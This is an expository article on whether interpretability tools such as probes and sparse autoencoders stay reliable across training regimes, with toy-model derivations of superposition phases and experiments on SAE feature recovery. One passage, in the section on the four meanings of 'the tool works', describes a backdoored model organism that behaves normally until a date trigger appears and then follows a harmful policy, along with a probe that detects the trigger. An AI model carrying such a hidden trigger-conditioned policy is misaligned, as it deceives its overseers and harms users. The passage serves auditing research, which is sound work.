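# Phase transitions in training and the reliability of interpretability tools

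## Interpretability tools, training regimes and phase transitions

Interpretability tools are methods for working out what a neural network represents or computes from its internal activity or weights. Much of the interest in them comes from AI safety, because tests of a model's answers cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, and examining the model's internals might reveal behaviour that the tests missed. Evidence on how well the tools work comes from a narrow range of networks. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that most comparisons of one popular kind of tool used language models from two families, Llama and Gemma.

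Developers set a network's hyperparameters before training begins. These include the learning rate, the width of the layers and the weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. Two networks with different hyperparameters can give the same answers but differ in internal structure. A training regime is a range of hyperparameters that produces networks with the same kind of internal structure. If regimes have sharp borders, as liquid water and steam do, an interpretability tool that works on one side of a border could fail on the other, even if the network's accuracy stays the same.

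### Activations, features and the tools that read them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. A list of *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in that space. In that case, the further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. Each coordinate corresponds to a single neuron, which often responds to several unrelated properties. One likely reason is superposition, in which the network stores more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

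A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, trained on labeled activations. To test whether a layer encodes the sentiment of a sentence, a researcher collects the layer's activations for positive and negative sentences and trains a probe to tell them apart. High accuracy on new sentences suggests that the layer encodes sentiment. A flexible probe can also succeed by exploiting accidental patterns, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels and report the difference in accuracy.

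Probes find only what their users thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild the activations of the network under study from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Its encoder takes an activation vector *h* and computes a longer vector *z* = σ(*W*_in *h* + *b*_in), where σ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The length of *z* is a multiple of *d*, commonly between 2 and 16 times. A decoder then produces the reconstruction *ĥ* = *W*_out *z* + *b*_out. Each column of *W*_out is an atom, one direction in the dictionary, and the entries of *z* fix how much of each atom goes into the sum. Training uses activations from a large body of text and minimises the average of

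‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum of the absolute values of *z*, weighted by λ, penalises the use of many atoms. Researchers use this sum instead of a count of the active atoms, which would be the more natural penalty, because the count's gradient is zero almost everywhere and so cannot guide training. They also typically hold every atom to unit length. Otherwise, training could shrink *z* and lengthen the atoms to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser. A common variant, the top-*k* SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z*, with *k* often between 32 and 150. After training, a person or a language model labels an atom by inspecting the texts that activate it most strongly.

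Researchers use circuit analysis to look for the components that together produce a behaviour and the connections between them. The basic operation is activation patching, in which the researcher runs the network on one input, replaces a component's activations with those from a different input, and measures how much the output changes. The researcher discards components and connections whose replacement changes the output little, and those that remain form the circuit. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

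Steering adds a vector *v* to a network's activations *h* while it runs, giving *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. A simple way to compute *v* is to take the mean activation on prompts the model refuses and subtract the mean on prompts it answers. Adding this vector pushes the model towards refusal. Steering can be used to control a model and to check the other tools. If a tool identifies a direction as representing refusal, adding that direction should change how often the model refuses.

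### Four meanings of "the tool works"

The least demanding sense is that the tool reconstructs the activations. For an SAE, the usual measure is variance explained, the share of the variation in *h* that *ĥ* reproduces. A high score can be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few enormous activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that captures little besides this direction still scores very well. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of what lay outside the dominant direction, where most of the content is likely to be.

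In a more ambitious sense, a tool is reliable if it finds the true features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers a true feature when its dictionary contains an atom that matches it, and researchers can measure this directly only when they built the features in themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) measured recovery on synthetic data. Three of the four SAE designs tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. An SAE can do this because many different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations. Classical theory guarantees a unique answer only when the true directions are close enough to perpendicular, and the features of a language model probably are not.

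A finding can also be right in the sense that the network uses what the tool has found. A probe may read out information that no later layer uses. Researchers test for causality by removing a feature to see whether the behaviour disappears (necessity), activating it alone to see whether the behaviour appears (sufficiency), and checking that unrelated behaviours don't change (specificity). A null result from removal is hard to interpret, because networks often hold the same information in several places. A positive result needs a baseline. When Korznikov and colleagues forced parts of their SAEs to stay random, those SAEs scored 0.73 on a causal editing test, against 0.72 for fully trained ones.

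An auditor mostly cares about whether the tool lets an investigator name a hidden behaviour. The usual test bed is a model organism, a model that researchers have trained to have a known hidden behaviour. In one case that Barez and colleagues recount, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a language model that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, such as the year 2024 in place of 2023, and then followed a harmful policy. They built a probe from pairs of short exchanges in which the model either admitted or denied doing something dangerous. The probe separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered prompt had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a random untriggered one. An investigator with only the probe's scores would know that something inside the model had changed, but not what the model was about to do. The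 natural measure of whether a tool helps investigators name the behaviour is how often they identify it with the tool, minus how often they do so without it.

### Phase transitions, order parameters and crossovers

A phase transition is a qualitative change in a system at a critical value of a setting, such as temperature. The change becomes sharp as the system grows large. For example, heating liquid water at ordinary pressure changes its density only a little until 100 °C, where it boils and its density falls by a factor of about 1,600. Density is the order parameter here, a measured quantity that distinguishes the phases. Water boils at a higher temperature under higher pressure, and a phase diagram is a chart of which phase occurs at each combination of temperature and pressure.

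The boiling line on that chart ends at about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres. Density jumps across the line, which makes boiling a first-order transition. The jump shrinks towards the end of the line and vanishes at the end point, where the transition is continuous, meaning that the difference between the two phases grows gradually from zero. At higher pressures, heating takes water from a dense fluid to a thin one through every density in between. This is a crossover, a fast but smooth change that does not sharpen as the system grows.

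Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, carry these definitions over to neural networks. In their theory the probability that training data and prior together assign to a value *m* of the order parameter is proportional to exp(−Λ*s*(*m*)). The function *s* is a cost, which weighs a poor fit to the data against the improbability of the required weights, and Λ is a number that grows with the size of the system. For large Λ the network almost certainly sits at the lowest point of *s*. A continuous transition arises from a cost such as

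*s*(*m*) = (*r*/2)*m*² + (*u*/4)*m*⁴, with *u* > 0.

While *r* is positive, the lowest point is *m* = 0. When a change of setting makes *r* negative, the lowest points move continuously outwards from zero and lie at ±√(−*r*/*u*). In a first-order transition, the cost has separate valleys, and the network's most probable state jumps from one to another when the second becomes deeper. The jump is sharper when the size Λ is larger. If one valley is deeper by 0.01, the shallower one is about 0.37 times as likely (*e*⁻¹) when Λ is 100, but its probability is negligible (*e*⁻¹⁰⁰ times that of the deeper one) when Λ is 10,000.

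Lavie and colleagues checked the theory on a single layer of attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between positions in a text. They trained it to copy the previous token (a word or piece of a word) and varied the amount of training data. With the standard softmax form of attention, the copying pattern appeared in a first-order transition near 300 training examples, and the error dropped abruptly. With a simplified linear form, the network passed continuously from ignoring the context to averaging over all of it, then gradually shifted to copying through a crossover. Fluctuations in the order parameter grow before a continuous transition, but a first-order transition can occur without this warning.

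Real networks are finite, so the quantities measured in them generally vary smoothly with the settings, even when the curve looks steep. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reserves the term "phase transition" for cases where the change in some statistic becomes sharper as width, data or compute grows. It also recommends using an order parameter other than the quantity to be explained. If only test accuracy jumps, the jump may be a property of the benchmark.

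### Training time, model settings and tool settings

Many of the best-known abrupt changes in neural networks happen during training. For example, Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied the formation of induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In the language models they studied, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and the models' use of context improved sharply in the same window. Other abrupt changes appear across settings such as weight decay or width. To find one, a researcher trains many networks to the end, each with a different value of the setting, and compares the trained networks.

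An abrupt change during training does not imply that the finished networks fall into different regimes, because every run may go through that change before it ends. Finished networks can also fall into different regimes even though each of them developed smoothly. The two kinds of change can be confused when training stops after a fixed number of steps. If a setting only delays the abrupt change, some values of that setting will push the change past the end of the run. The finished networks then seem to divide into two phases, when some of them only needed more training.

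The tool's own settings can also produce a boundary. An SAE's user chooses λ or *k*, the dictionary size and the starting weights. In a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50% of the atoms may almost never activate, and two SAEs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their atoms. Suppose that stronger weight decay halves the size of a network's activations and changes nothing else. The squared error in the SAE's objective then falls to a quarter but the sparsity penalty only to a half, so the same λ gives the penalty twice as much weight relative to the error. Unless the researcher rescales the activations first, the SAE could start to lose features at some value of the weight decay even though the network's representation has changed only in scale.

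The massive activations that Delisle and Tan describe are a real example of a model property and a tool choice acting together. In the affected models, separately trained SAEs shared only 4 to 39.5% of their 50 most important features. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, the shared portion rose to between 73 and 99.5%, even though the models were unchanged.

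### Origins of the question and a testable form

In the 1980s, physicists' early work on phase transitions in learning concerned how many patterns a perceptron, a single-layer network, can store. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) dates the wider application of the idea to neural networks to the 1990s, and cites a caution from Bahri and colleagues that the term is a metaphor in deep learning. Interest revived with experiments on grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data.

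The link to interpretability came from Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), which criticized methods that examine only a model's final state and ignore how it developed. A structure in a finished network might be left over from early training and no longer have a function, like the human tailbone. Saphra proposed repeating each analysis at several points during training. The same reasoning applies to training settings, because an analysis of one finished network might not hold for a network trained differently.

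To test this question, an experimenter can train networks that differ in one setting but reach the same accuracy on the same task, then measure whether a tool's success rate jumps as that setting varies. Accuracy must be equal because a tool can hardly find a solution that a network never learned. The experimenter has to specify in advance which of the four kinds of success counts, keep the tool's configuration fixed, and repeat the measurement over several random seeds to distinguish a jump from ordinary variation. If the success rate drops sharply and retuning the tool restores it, the fixed configuration was at least part of the cause.

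Two further checks guard against false conclusions. The first is a null control, which runs the tool on a network where there is nothing to find, such as one with random weights. This is needed because Barez and colleagues cite a result that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm of the researcher's choosing. The second is to repeat the sweep with larger networks and compare the range of settings over which success climbs from 10% to 90%. The change is a crossover if that range is the same at every width, but a range that keeps narrowing as the networks grow is evidence of a phase transition.

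## When a small model represents all of its features

In a small enough model, researchers can calculate where the border between two training regimes should lie and then check the prediction against trained networks. The usual example is the toy model that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The model compresses a long list of features into a narrow layer and is trained to reconstruct the list from that layer. Researchers generate the features themselves, so they can check exactly which ones the layer represents.

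### The toy model and its loss

The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, which are the strengths of *n* features. Any single input contains mostly zeros. In the original version each feature is zero with some fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies *x* by a matrix *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns to produce its activations:

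*h* = *Wx*.

The number *m* is the width of the model, and it is smaller than *n*. Column *i* of the matrix, written *w*ᵢ, is the direction that represents feature *i*, and *h* is the sum of the directions of the active features, each scaled by its strength. To rebuild the input, the network multiplies *h* by the same matrix transposed, adds a bias *b* and applies a ReLU:

*y* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

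Written out for one feature, this is

*y*ᵢ = ReLU(‖*w*ᵢ‖²*x*ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)*x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ).

The first term reflects the feature's own strength. The sum is interference from other active features whose directions overlap with *w*ᵢ. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise the average of Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)², where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*.

Without the ReLU, a network with *m* dimensions does best by keeping the *m* most important features at right angles to each other and dropping the rest. Elhage and colleagues found that with the ReLU, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions when inputs are sparse. They trained a model with two dimensions on five features of varying importance. When all the features were usually active, the model kept only the two most important. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with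 the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A smaller case shows why sparse inputs make overlap worthwhile. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider two features that share one dimension. Each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other, and has strength 1 when active. The network can store the first feature and always output zero for the second, which gives an expected squared error of *p*. Or it can store the features in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and read them back as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). This is exact unless both features are active, in which case they cancel and the network outputs zero for both. The expected squared error is then 2*p*² overall, which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.05,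 sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for dropping a feature.

The ReLU is essential here because, without it, the readout for the second feature would be −1 when only the first is active. With the ReLU, an error requires two features to be active at once. As features become sparser, this becomes rare much faster than a single feature being active.

Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one dimension at many combinations of sparsity and relative importance. The trained models fell into three regions with apparently sharp borders. In one region the model did not represent the second feature, in another the two features shared the dimension, and in the third the dimension represented only the second feature. They also calculated the loss of each arrangement and found that the arrangement with the lowest loss changes abruptly where two of the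 loss curves cross, so the transition is first-order.

### From partial to full representation

Two features are too few to tell us much about a language model, which probably represents a very large number. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied the same model when both the number of features *n* and the width are large. They gave all features equal importance and the same probability *p* of being active, so an input has *E* = *np* active features on average. Active features had strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2. In their main experiments, they varied the width while keeping *n* at 10,000 and *E* at 50.

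At small widths, the features split into two groups even though they were statistically identical. In one group, the feature directions had lengths of order one. In the other, the lengths had shrunk almost to zero, so those features were effectively absent from the activations. As the width increased, more features joined the first group, and above a critical width *m*\* all the features were represented. Guo and colleagues call the phases below and above *m*\* partial and full representation.

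Their order parameter is based on the participation ratio,

*r* = (Σᵢ *s*ᵢ²)² / Σᵢ *s*ᵢ⁴,

where *s*ᵢ is the length of *w*ᵢ. If *k* directions have the same length *s* and the rest are zero, this equals (*ks*²)²/(*ks*⁴) = *k*, so *r* counts the represented features without needing a cutoff. The fraction *r*/*n* is below 1 under the critical width and rises to 1 without a jump. The transition is therefore continuous, unlike the first-order transition with two features.

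Superposition occurs on both sides of this transition, because *r* was larger than *m* at every width. To explain why, Guo and colleagues consider a model in which *m* features each have their own dimension, then add one more feature that points opposite to an existing one. The benefit is proportional to the chance that the new feature is active, *E*/*n*. The two features interfere only when both are active, which has probability (*E*/*n*)². When features are sparse and independent, the benefit always outweighs the interference. This version of the model therefore has no regime without superposition for sparse inputs, unless training also penalises superposition. Elhage and colleagues had hoped that every model has such a regime, because the borders in their diagrams were sharp. They could remove superposition with a penalty on the activations, but the loss went up.

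Stopping training too early does not appear to explain the missing features. Every run began with all 10,000 directions at length 1, so training had removed the features that were missing at the end. Extending the runs from 30,000 to 50,000 steps did not change the results, and ten random seeds gave almost identical values of *r*/*n* in the settings where Guo and colleagues tried them. The evidence that the transition is sharp is weaker. Sharpness requires *n*, *m* and *E* all to be large, with *E* and *m* much smaller than *n*. The published phase diagrams all use 10,000 features, so they do not show whether the transition narrows as the system grows. In theory, fluctuations in *r*/*n* between seeds should grow near a continuous transition, but they increased only mildly.

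### Deriving the critical width

Guo and colleagues explain the transition with what they call the partial random projection approximation. It assumes that *r* features have directions of the same length and the same bias, and that the other *n* − *r* have none. The loss per feature is then a weighted average:

*L* = (*r*/*n*) *L*_rep + (1 − *r*/*n*) *L*_unrep.

When a model does not represent a feature, its best output for that feature is a constant. The error is then the feature's variance, which is about (4/3)(*E*/*n*) for strengths between 0 and 2. With 50 active features out of 10,000, the error is about 0.0066 at any width.

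Represented features interfere with each other, and the amount of interference depends on how far apart *r* directions can be in *m* dimensions. The average squared overlap between *r* unit vectors is at least (*r* − *m*)/(*m*(*r* − 1)), a result called the Welch bound. When *r* is much larger than *m*, this minimum is close to 1/*m*, the average for randomly chosen directions. About *Er*/*n* represented features are active on a typical input, each with a mean squared strength of 4/3, so the interference has a variance of about (4/3)*Er*/(*nm*). Guo and colleagues treat it as Gaussian noise. If all 10,000 features are represented at a width of 265, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.5, half the average strength of an active feature.

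The network can filter out much of this noise with a negative bias, which keeps the outputs of inactive features at zero but also makes active features look weaker. Inactive features outnumber active ones by about 200 to 1, so the best threshold is high. In the limit it lies √(2 log(*n*/*E*)) standard deviations above zero, or about 3.3 here, with log the natural logarithm. The error that remains is

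*L*_rep ≈ (2/3)(*E*²*r*/(*n*²*m*)) log(*n*/*E*).

The last step is to choose the *r* that minimises the total loss. Since *L*_rep is itself proportional to *r*, the interference part of the total grows with *r*². Every added feature suffers interference and also causes it for the others. The cost of dropping features falls only linearly as *r* rises. The two balance at

*r* = *nm* / (*E* log(*n*/*E*)),

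as long as this is less than *n*. It reaches *n* at the critical width,

*m*\* = *E* log(*n*/*E*).

For 10,000 features with 50 active, this gives a width of 50 × log 200 ≈ 50 × 5.30 ≈ 265. Finding the width at which representing a feature becomes better than dropping it would give half that, about 132, because this comparison ignores the harm to other features.

The scaling is better supported than the constant in front of it. When Guo and colleagues varied *E* and divided each width by *E* log(*n*/*E*), the transition points for different values of *E* lined up. In the setting with 50 active features, they treat trained networks as representing all features from a width of 350, somewhat above the predicted 265. The constant equals 1 only for this distribution of strengths, and the formula for it fails when the distribution changes. It predicts that a narrower spread of strengths lowers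 the critical width, but in trained networks the width rose. A numerical solution of the same approximation gets the direction right, so the error comes from the simplifications used to derive the short formula.

The loss also behaves differently on each side. Far below the critical width, most of it comes from dropped features. It is about (4/3)*E*/*n*, which is proportional to the number of active features and hardly changes with width. Far above the critical width it is about

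*L* ≈ (2/3)(*E*²/(*nm*)) log(*n*/*E*),

which grows roughly with the square of *E* and falls in proportion to 1/*m*. In the example this gives a loss of about 0.0009 at a width of 1,000 and half as much at 2,000. A plot of loss against width bends near *m*\*, and a researcher could look for the bend without examining the model's internals.

Some indirect evidence suggests that language models behave the same way. Guo and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who found that loss falls as 1/*m* in openly available models, and Sarkar and Deka, who trained narrow models to imitate a language model and found that the loss stopped improving below a width that scales as *E* log(*n*/*E*). Neither result comes from counting the represented features directly, and researchers disagree about whether superposition has been misdiagnosed in some real networks.

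### Features that occur at different rates

Real features are unlikely to be equally common. Guo and colleagues therefore made the frequency of the *i*th most common feature proportional to *i*^(−ε), where a larger ε means a more uneven distribution, and kept the mean number of active features fixed. The critical width increased with ε. It also increased when the number of active features varied more from one input to the next. At small widths, the model was more likely to represent common features, and as the width grew, it represented the rarest features last. This matters for an audit because a hidden behaviour may depend on a feature that rarely occurs in training.

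However, unevenness lowered the loss. Common features took up a larger share of the dimensions and had less interference. Guo and colleagues' calculation for small differences in frequency reproduces the direction of this effect but overestimates its size.

The two phases disappear when frequencies are very uneven. With ε = 2, the lengths of the directions varied smoothly from common to rare features even at small widths, with no gap between represented and vanished features. The transition was well defined only up to about ε = 1. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, so if the features of a language model do the same, they are near the limit of that range.

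### The link to compressed sensing

The formula for the critical width also appears in compressed sensing, which recovers a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a smaller number of measurements. Shi and colleagues explain that about *k* log(*n*/*k*) measurements are enough to recover every list of *n* numbers with at most *k* nonzero entries. The measurements must have suitable properties, which random ones usually do, and the decoder must search for a sparse list that fits them. The activations *h* = *Wx* are *m* measurements of *x*, so the required width has the same form as Guo and colleagues' result. The logarithm reflects the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* features are active, since identifying one of these choices takes on the order of *k* log(*n*/*k*) bits of information.

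Guo and colleagues study which matrix *W* training will produce, whereas compressed sensing researchers take *W* as given and study whether a decoder can recover the input. The answers to both questions scale in the same way because the network is trained through its own decoder. Storing a feature no longer reduces the loss when interference makes that feature too hard to recover accurately.

The required width also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues report a result by Garg and colleagues that a single linear map needs a width that grows nearly as *k*² if it has to work for every combination of *k* active features. The toy model's own readout, a linear map followed by a ReLU, falls between the two. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that, when features are either on or off and their directions are well spread out, this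 readout identifies the active features with high probability on random inputs with up to about *m*/log *n* of them.

The guarantee is much weaker if it must cover every possible input. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that the number of active features can then be only about √*m*. If 10,000 directions in 265 dimensions all met at the same angle, their formula would guarantee correct readings for any 8 active features. In Guo and colleagues' example, 50 are active on average. A readout that works on typical inputs could therefore fail on an unusual combination of features, which matters if an auditor is looking for behaviour that only unusual inputs trigger.

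### What a tool can find on each side

Below the critical width, some features are missing from the activations. If *w*ᵢ is zero, *h* is the same whether feature *i* is active or not, so no probe, SAE or other tool that reads *h* can detect the feature, even with more data and better tuning. At a width of 100 in the example, the formula gives about 3,800 represented features, which leaves more than 6,000 that no tool could recover. The usual measure of an SAE's quality would not reveal this problem, because the missing features contribute nothing to the activations. An SAE could reconstruct *h* perfectly and still have no atom for most of the features in the data.

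The toy model's features are independent, but a real network's may not be. If a missing feature usually occurs together with a represented one, a probe trained to detect the first could succeed by reading the second. A feature absent from one layer might also be present in another. But a later computation that depends only on *h* can't use a feature missing from *h*, so an auditor would be correct to report that the feature is absent from that layer.

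Above the critical width, the model represents every feature, but interference can still hide features from a weak decoder. Shi and colleagues show that when features are independent and equally variable, linear readouts can explain on average at most a fraction *m*/*n* of each feature's variance. In Guo and colleagues' example, this limit is 10% at a width of 1,000, while the loss formula implies that the ReLU readout explains about 87%. The linear readout does badly because it lets interference through on the 99.5% of inputs where the feature is inactive. A probe used as a classifier applies a threshold to its output, so it may detect a feature well even if it estimates the feature's strength poorly. A low score for a linear readout is therefore poor evidence that a feature is absent.

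The distinction matters most for claims that a model lacks something. Elhage and colleagues argue that a complete list of a network's features would help show that it has no mechanism for, say, deliberate deception. Compressed sensing can recover feature strengths once the feature directions are known. In a trained language model the directions are unknown, and whether SAEs can find them is a separate experimental question.

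### A false border in a sweep of sparsity

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) mapped the same toy model at a much smaller scale. He fixed the width at 20 and trained networks with 20, 40, 80 and 160 equally important features at seven levels of sparsity, using three random seeds for each combination.

The first sweep produced a false border. With 20 features and 20 dimensions, every feature can have its own dimension, so the correct solution has no superposition at any sparsity. Yet about 8% of features appeared to share dimensions when inputs were 95% sparse, and about 82% did at 99%. When Bal trained the networks for 8,000 steps instead of 1,500, all the sharing disappeared and the loss fell to nearly zero. At high sparsity, each feature appears in few training batches, so the network learns it slowly. Averaging over seeds would not have exposed the problem, because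 every seed was trained for the same number of steps. Bal noticed it because he already knew the correct solution, which a researcher mapping a less well-understood model would not know.

Results for larger numbers of features depend on how one measures sharing. Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature as

*D*ᵢ = ‖*w*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*ŵ*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)²,

where *ŵ*ᵢ is *w*ᵢ scaled to unit length. It is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 1/2 for a member of an opposite pair and 2/5 for a corner of a pentagon, and the values for all features add up to at most *m*. Bal's formula leaves out the scaling to unit length, which can make a shared dimension look like a private one. With fully dense inputs he classifies 100% of features as "dedicated" even when 160 of them occupy 20 dimensions, where at most 20 could have their own. His formula gives every feature a score of 1 whenever *WW*ᵀ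 is the identity matrix, as it can be when the network acts as a simple linear projection. A fall in the "dedicated" fraction is therefore better read as a sign that the network has left this linear solution.

With 40 features, the fraction had already fallen to 26% at 30% sparsity. With 80 or 160 features, it was still 100% at 30% sparsity, fell to about half at 60% and reached zero at 80%. The drop therefore came at higher sparsity when there were more features, although Bal states the reverse in the caption. A likely reason is that, at a given sparsity, having more features means more are active at once, which causes more interference.

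At the extreme of 160 features and 99% sparsity, Bal found an arrangement he calls diffuse sharing. Every feature had a score of about 0.08, low enough for his procedure to flag it as possibly unrepresented. But the features' directions had a mean squared length of about 1.40, so the network represented all the features, with each direction overlapping slightly with many others. Restoring the missing scaling raises the score to about 0.11, close to the 0.125 each feature would get if 20 dimensions were divided equally among 160 features.

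This looks like Guo and colleagues' full representation. An average of 1.6 features are active, so their formula gives a critical width of 1.6 × log 100 ≈ 7, well below the actual width of 20. At 90% sparsity the formula gives about 37, which is above the actual width, and Bal found a wide range of scores there. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes many active features. By the score alone, all 160 features would have counted as missing from a network that represented all of them. Bal avoided this misreading only because he also checked the lengths of the directions.

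## Sparse autoencoders tested on known features

Researchers studying a trained network have to infer both the feature directions and their strengths from recorded activations. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning, and training an SAE is one way to attempt it. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians, Levine (2026) explains that classical theorems guarantee a unique dictionary if the features are exactly sparse and occur in well-spread combinations. Features in real networks tend to occur together, so the guarantee does not cover them. Researchers therefore test SAEs on activations they generate from planted features.

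### The MAIS-O43 problem

Levine asks when the best possible dictionary recovers the true directions and when it merges directions that occur together. A public collection of problems accompanying the survey includes an experiment on this question, MAIS-O43, which would produce a phase diagram for SAEs. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) describes the protocol and reports the first measurements.

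The experimenter draws 256 random directions *v*ᵢ of unit length in a 64-dimensional space. Each activation is a sum

*y* = Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*v*ᵢ,

in which most of the strengths *x*ᵢ are zero. A feature is active with probability 1/32 and then has a strength between 1 and 2, so about 8 features are active at once. The features form 128 pairs of a parent and a child. In a nested pair, the child can be active only when its parent is, just as a sentence about a dog is always a sentence about an animal. The nesting fraction γ is the share of pairs that are nested.

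The experiment uses a plain SAE with a ReLU encoder and a penalty λ on the sum of the code's entries. The grid has 165 cells, combining 11 values of γ, five values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.01, and dictionaries of 128, 256 or 512 atoms. With 20 different sets of starting weights per cell, the full experiment requires 3,300 SAEs.

The protocol scores atoms by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An SAE recovers the dictionary if each of the 256 features has its own atom with a cosine of at least 0.95, which means an angle of about 18 degrees or less. An atom merges two features if it lies within 0.05 of a weighted sum of their directions, with both weights at least 0.1, and its cosine with each feature is at most 0.9. A feature is split if two or more atoms have a cosine of at least 0.95 with it.

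The sparsity penalty is a reason to expect merging. Suppose a parent and child are perpendicular and both active with strength 1. Two atoms along the true directions need entries of 1 and 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single atom along the diagonal between them needs one entry of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. The research agenda behind MAIS-O43 proves that, for a population with only two nested features, the best dictionary has one atom for the parent, one for the joint direction, and none for the child alone.

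### Neither recovery nor merging

Plascencia followed the protocol exactly in ten of the 165 cells, training 200 SAEs. None recovered the dictionary, and none contained a merged atom. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, with a squared error of at most about 0.1% of the activations' average squared length. But only 215 of the 51,200 features (256 for each of the 200 SAEs) matched an atom of their own.

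Plascencia found the atom with the highest cosine similarity to each true feature, then took the median of these similarities. The cell averages ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. 256 random atoms would give a median of about 0.34, so training turned the atoms towards the features, but rarely close enough to identify them. The codes were also 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. Plascencia calls this combination of accurate reconstruction, poor alignment and dense codes the diffuse phase.

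The penalty made some difference. These are averages over 20 SAEs with 256 atoms each, trained on data in which half the pairs were nested and about 2.4% of the features were active at once:

| Penalty λ | Median best cosine | Features (of 256) with a cosine of at least 0.90 | Share of atoms active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.47 | 2.2 | 31% |
| 0.0003 | 0.51 | 9.6 | 29% |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 15.4 | 30% |
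| 0.003 | 0.73 | 23.1 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.0 | 48% |

Alignment peaked at λ = 0.003 and then fell. Doubling the dictionary to 512 atoms at λ = 0.001 raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%, and 5 of the 20 larger SAEs split a feature. Nesting had little effect. At λ = 0.01, the median best cosine stayed near 0.58 with up to half the pairs nested and dropped to 0.47 with all of them nested. This drop may have another cause, because nesting also makes a child feature rarer, active in 1 in 1,024 samples instead of 1 in 32.

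Plascencia tested whether too little training or the choice of optimizer could explain the result in the best-aligned of the 256-atom cells. Doubling the number of updates raised the median best cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. The protocol computes each update from all 262,144 training samples, whereas practitioners use small random batches. With batches of 4,096 and the same data and random seeds, the SAEs levelled off at 0.739. They also trained about 64 times faster, which made it practical to run the whole grid.

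Plascencia then trained all 3,300 SAEs with small batches and again found no recovery and no merging. The 1,100 SAEs with 128 atoms could not have recovered 256 features, so only the other 2,200 test recovery. The best cell matched only 4.6% of the features on average.

"Phase" is a loose term here. Plascencia tested a single system size and found the same pattern in every cell, so the grid contains no border between recovery and failure that could be tested for sharpening. All the results also come from one random draw of the 256 directions and one plain SAE design. Within a single cell, 20 failures in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

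### Why reconstruction is a poor guide to recovery

An SAE can reconstruct activations without finding the true features. For example, a dictionary of the 64 coordinate axes and their 64 opposites can rebuild any 64-dimensional activation exactly with at most 64 active atoms, one from each opposite pair. The SAEs in Plascencia's ten cells averaged between 75 and 123 active atoms, so accurate reconstruction did little to constrain them to the true directions. The penalty applies to the sum of the entries rather than their number, and at the largest λ nearly half the atoms were active.

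A top-*k* SAE limits the number of active atoms directly. Bal trained such SAEs on the activations of a toy model that compressed 32 features of decreasing importance into 8 dimensions. The model had dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22. Each SAE had 128 atoms, and Bal counted a feature as recovered if some atom had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. The results are averages over three seeds:

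| Active atoms *k* | Reconstruction loss | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |

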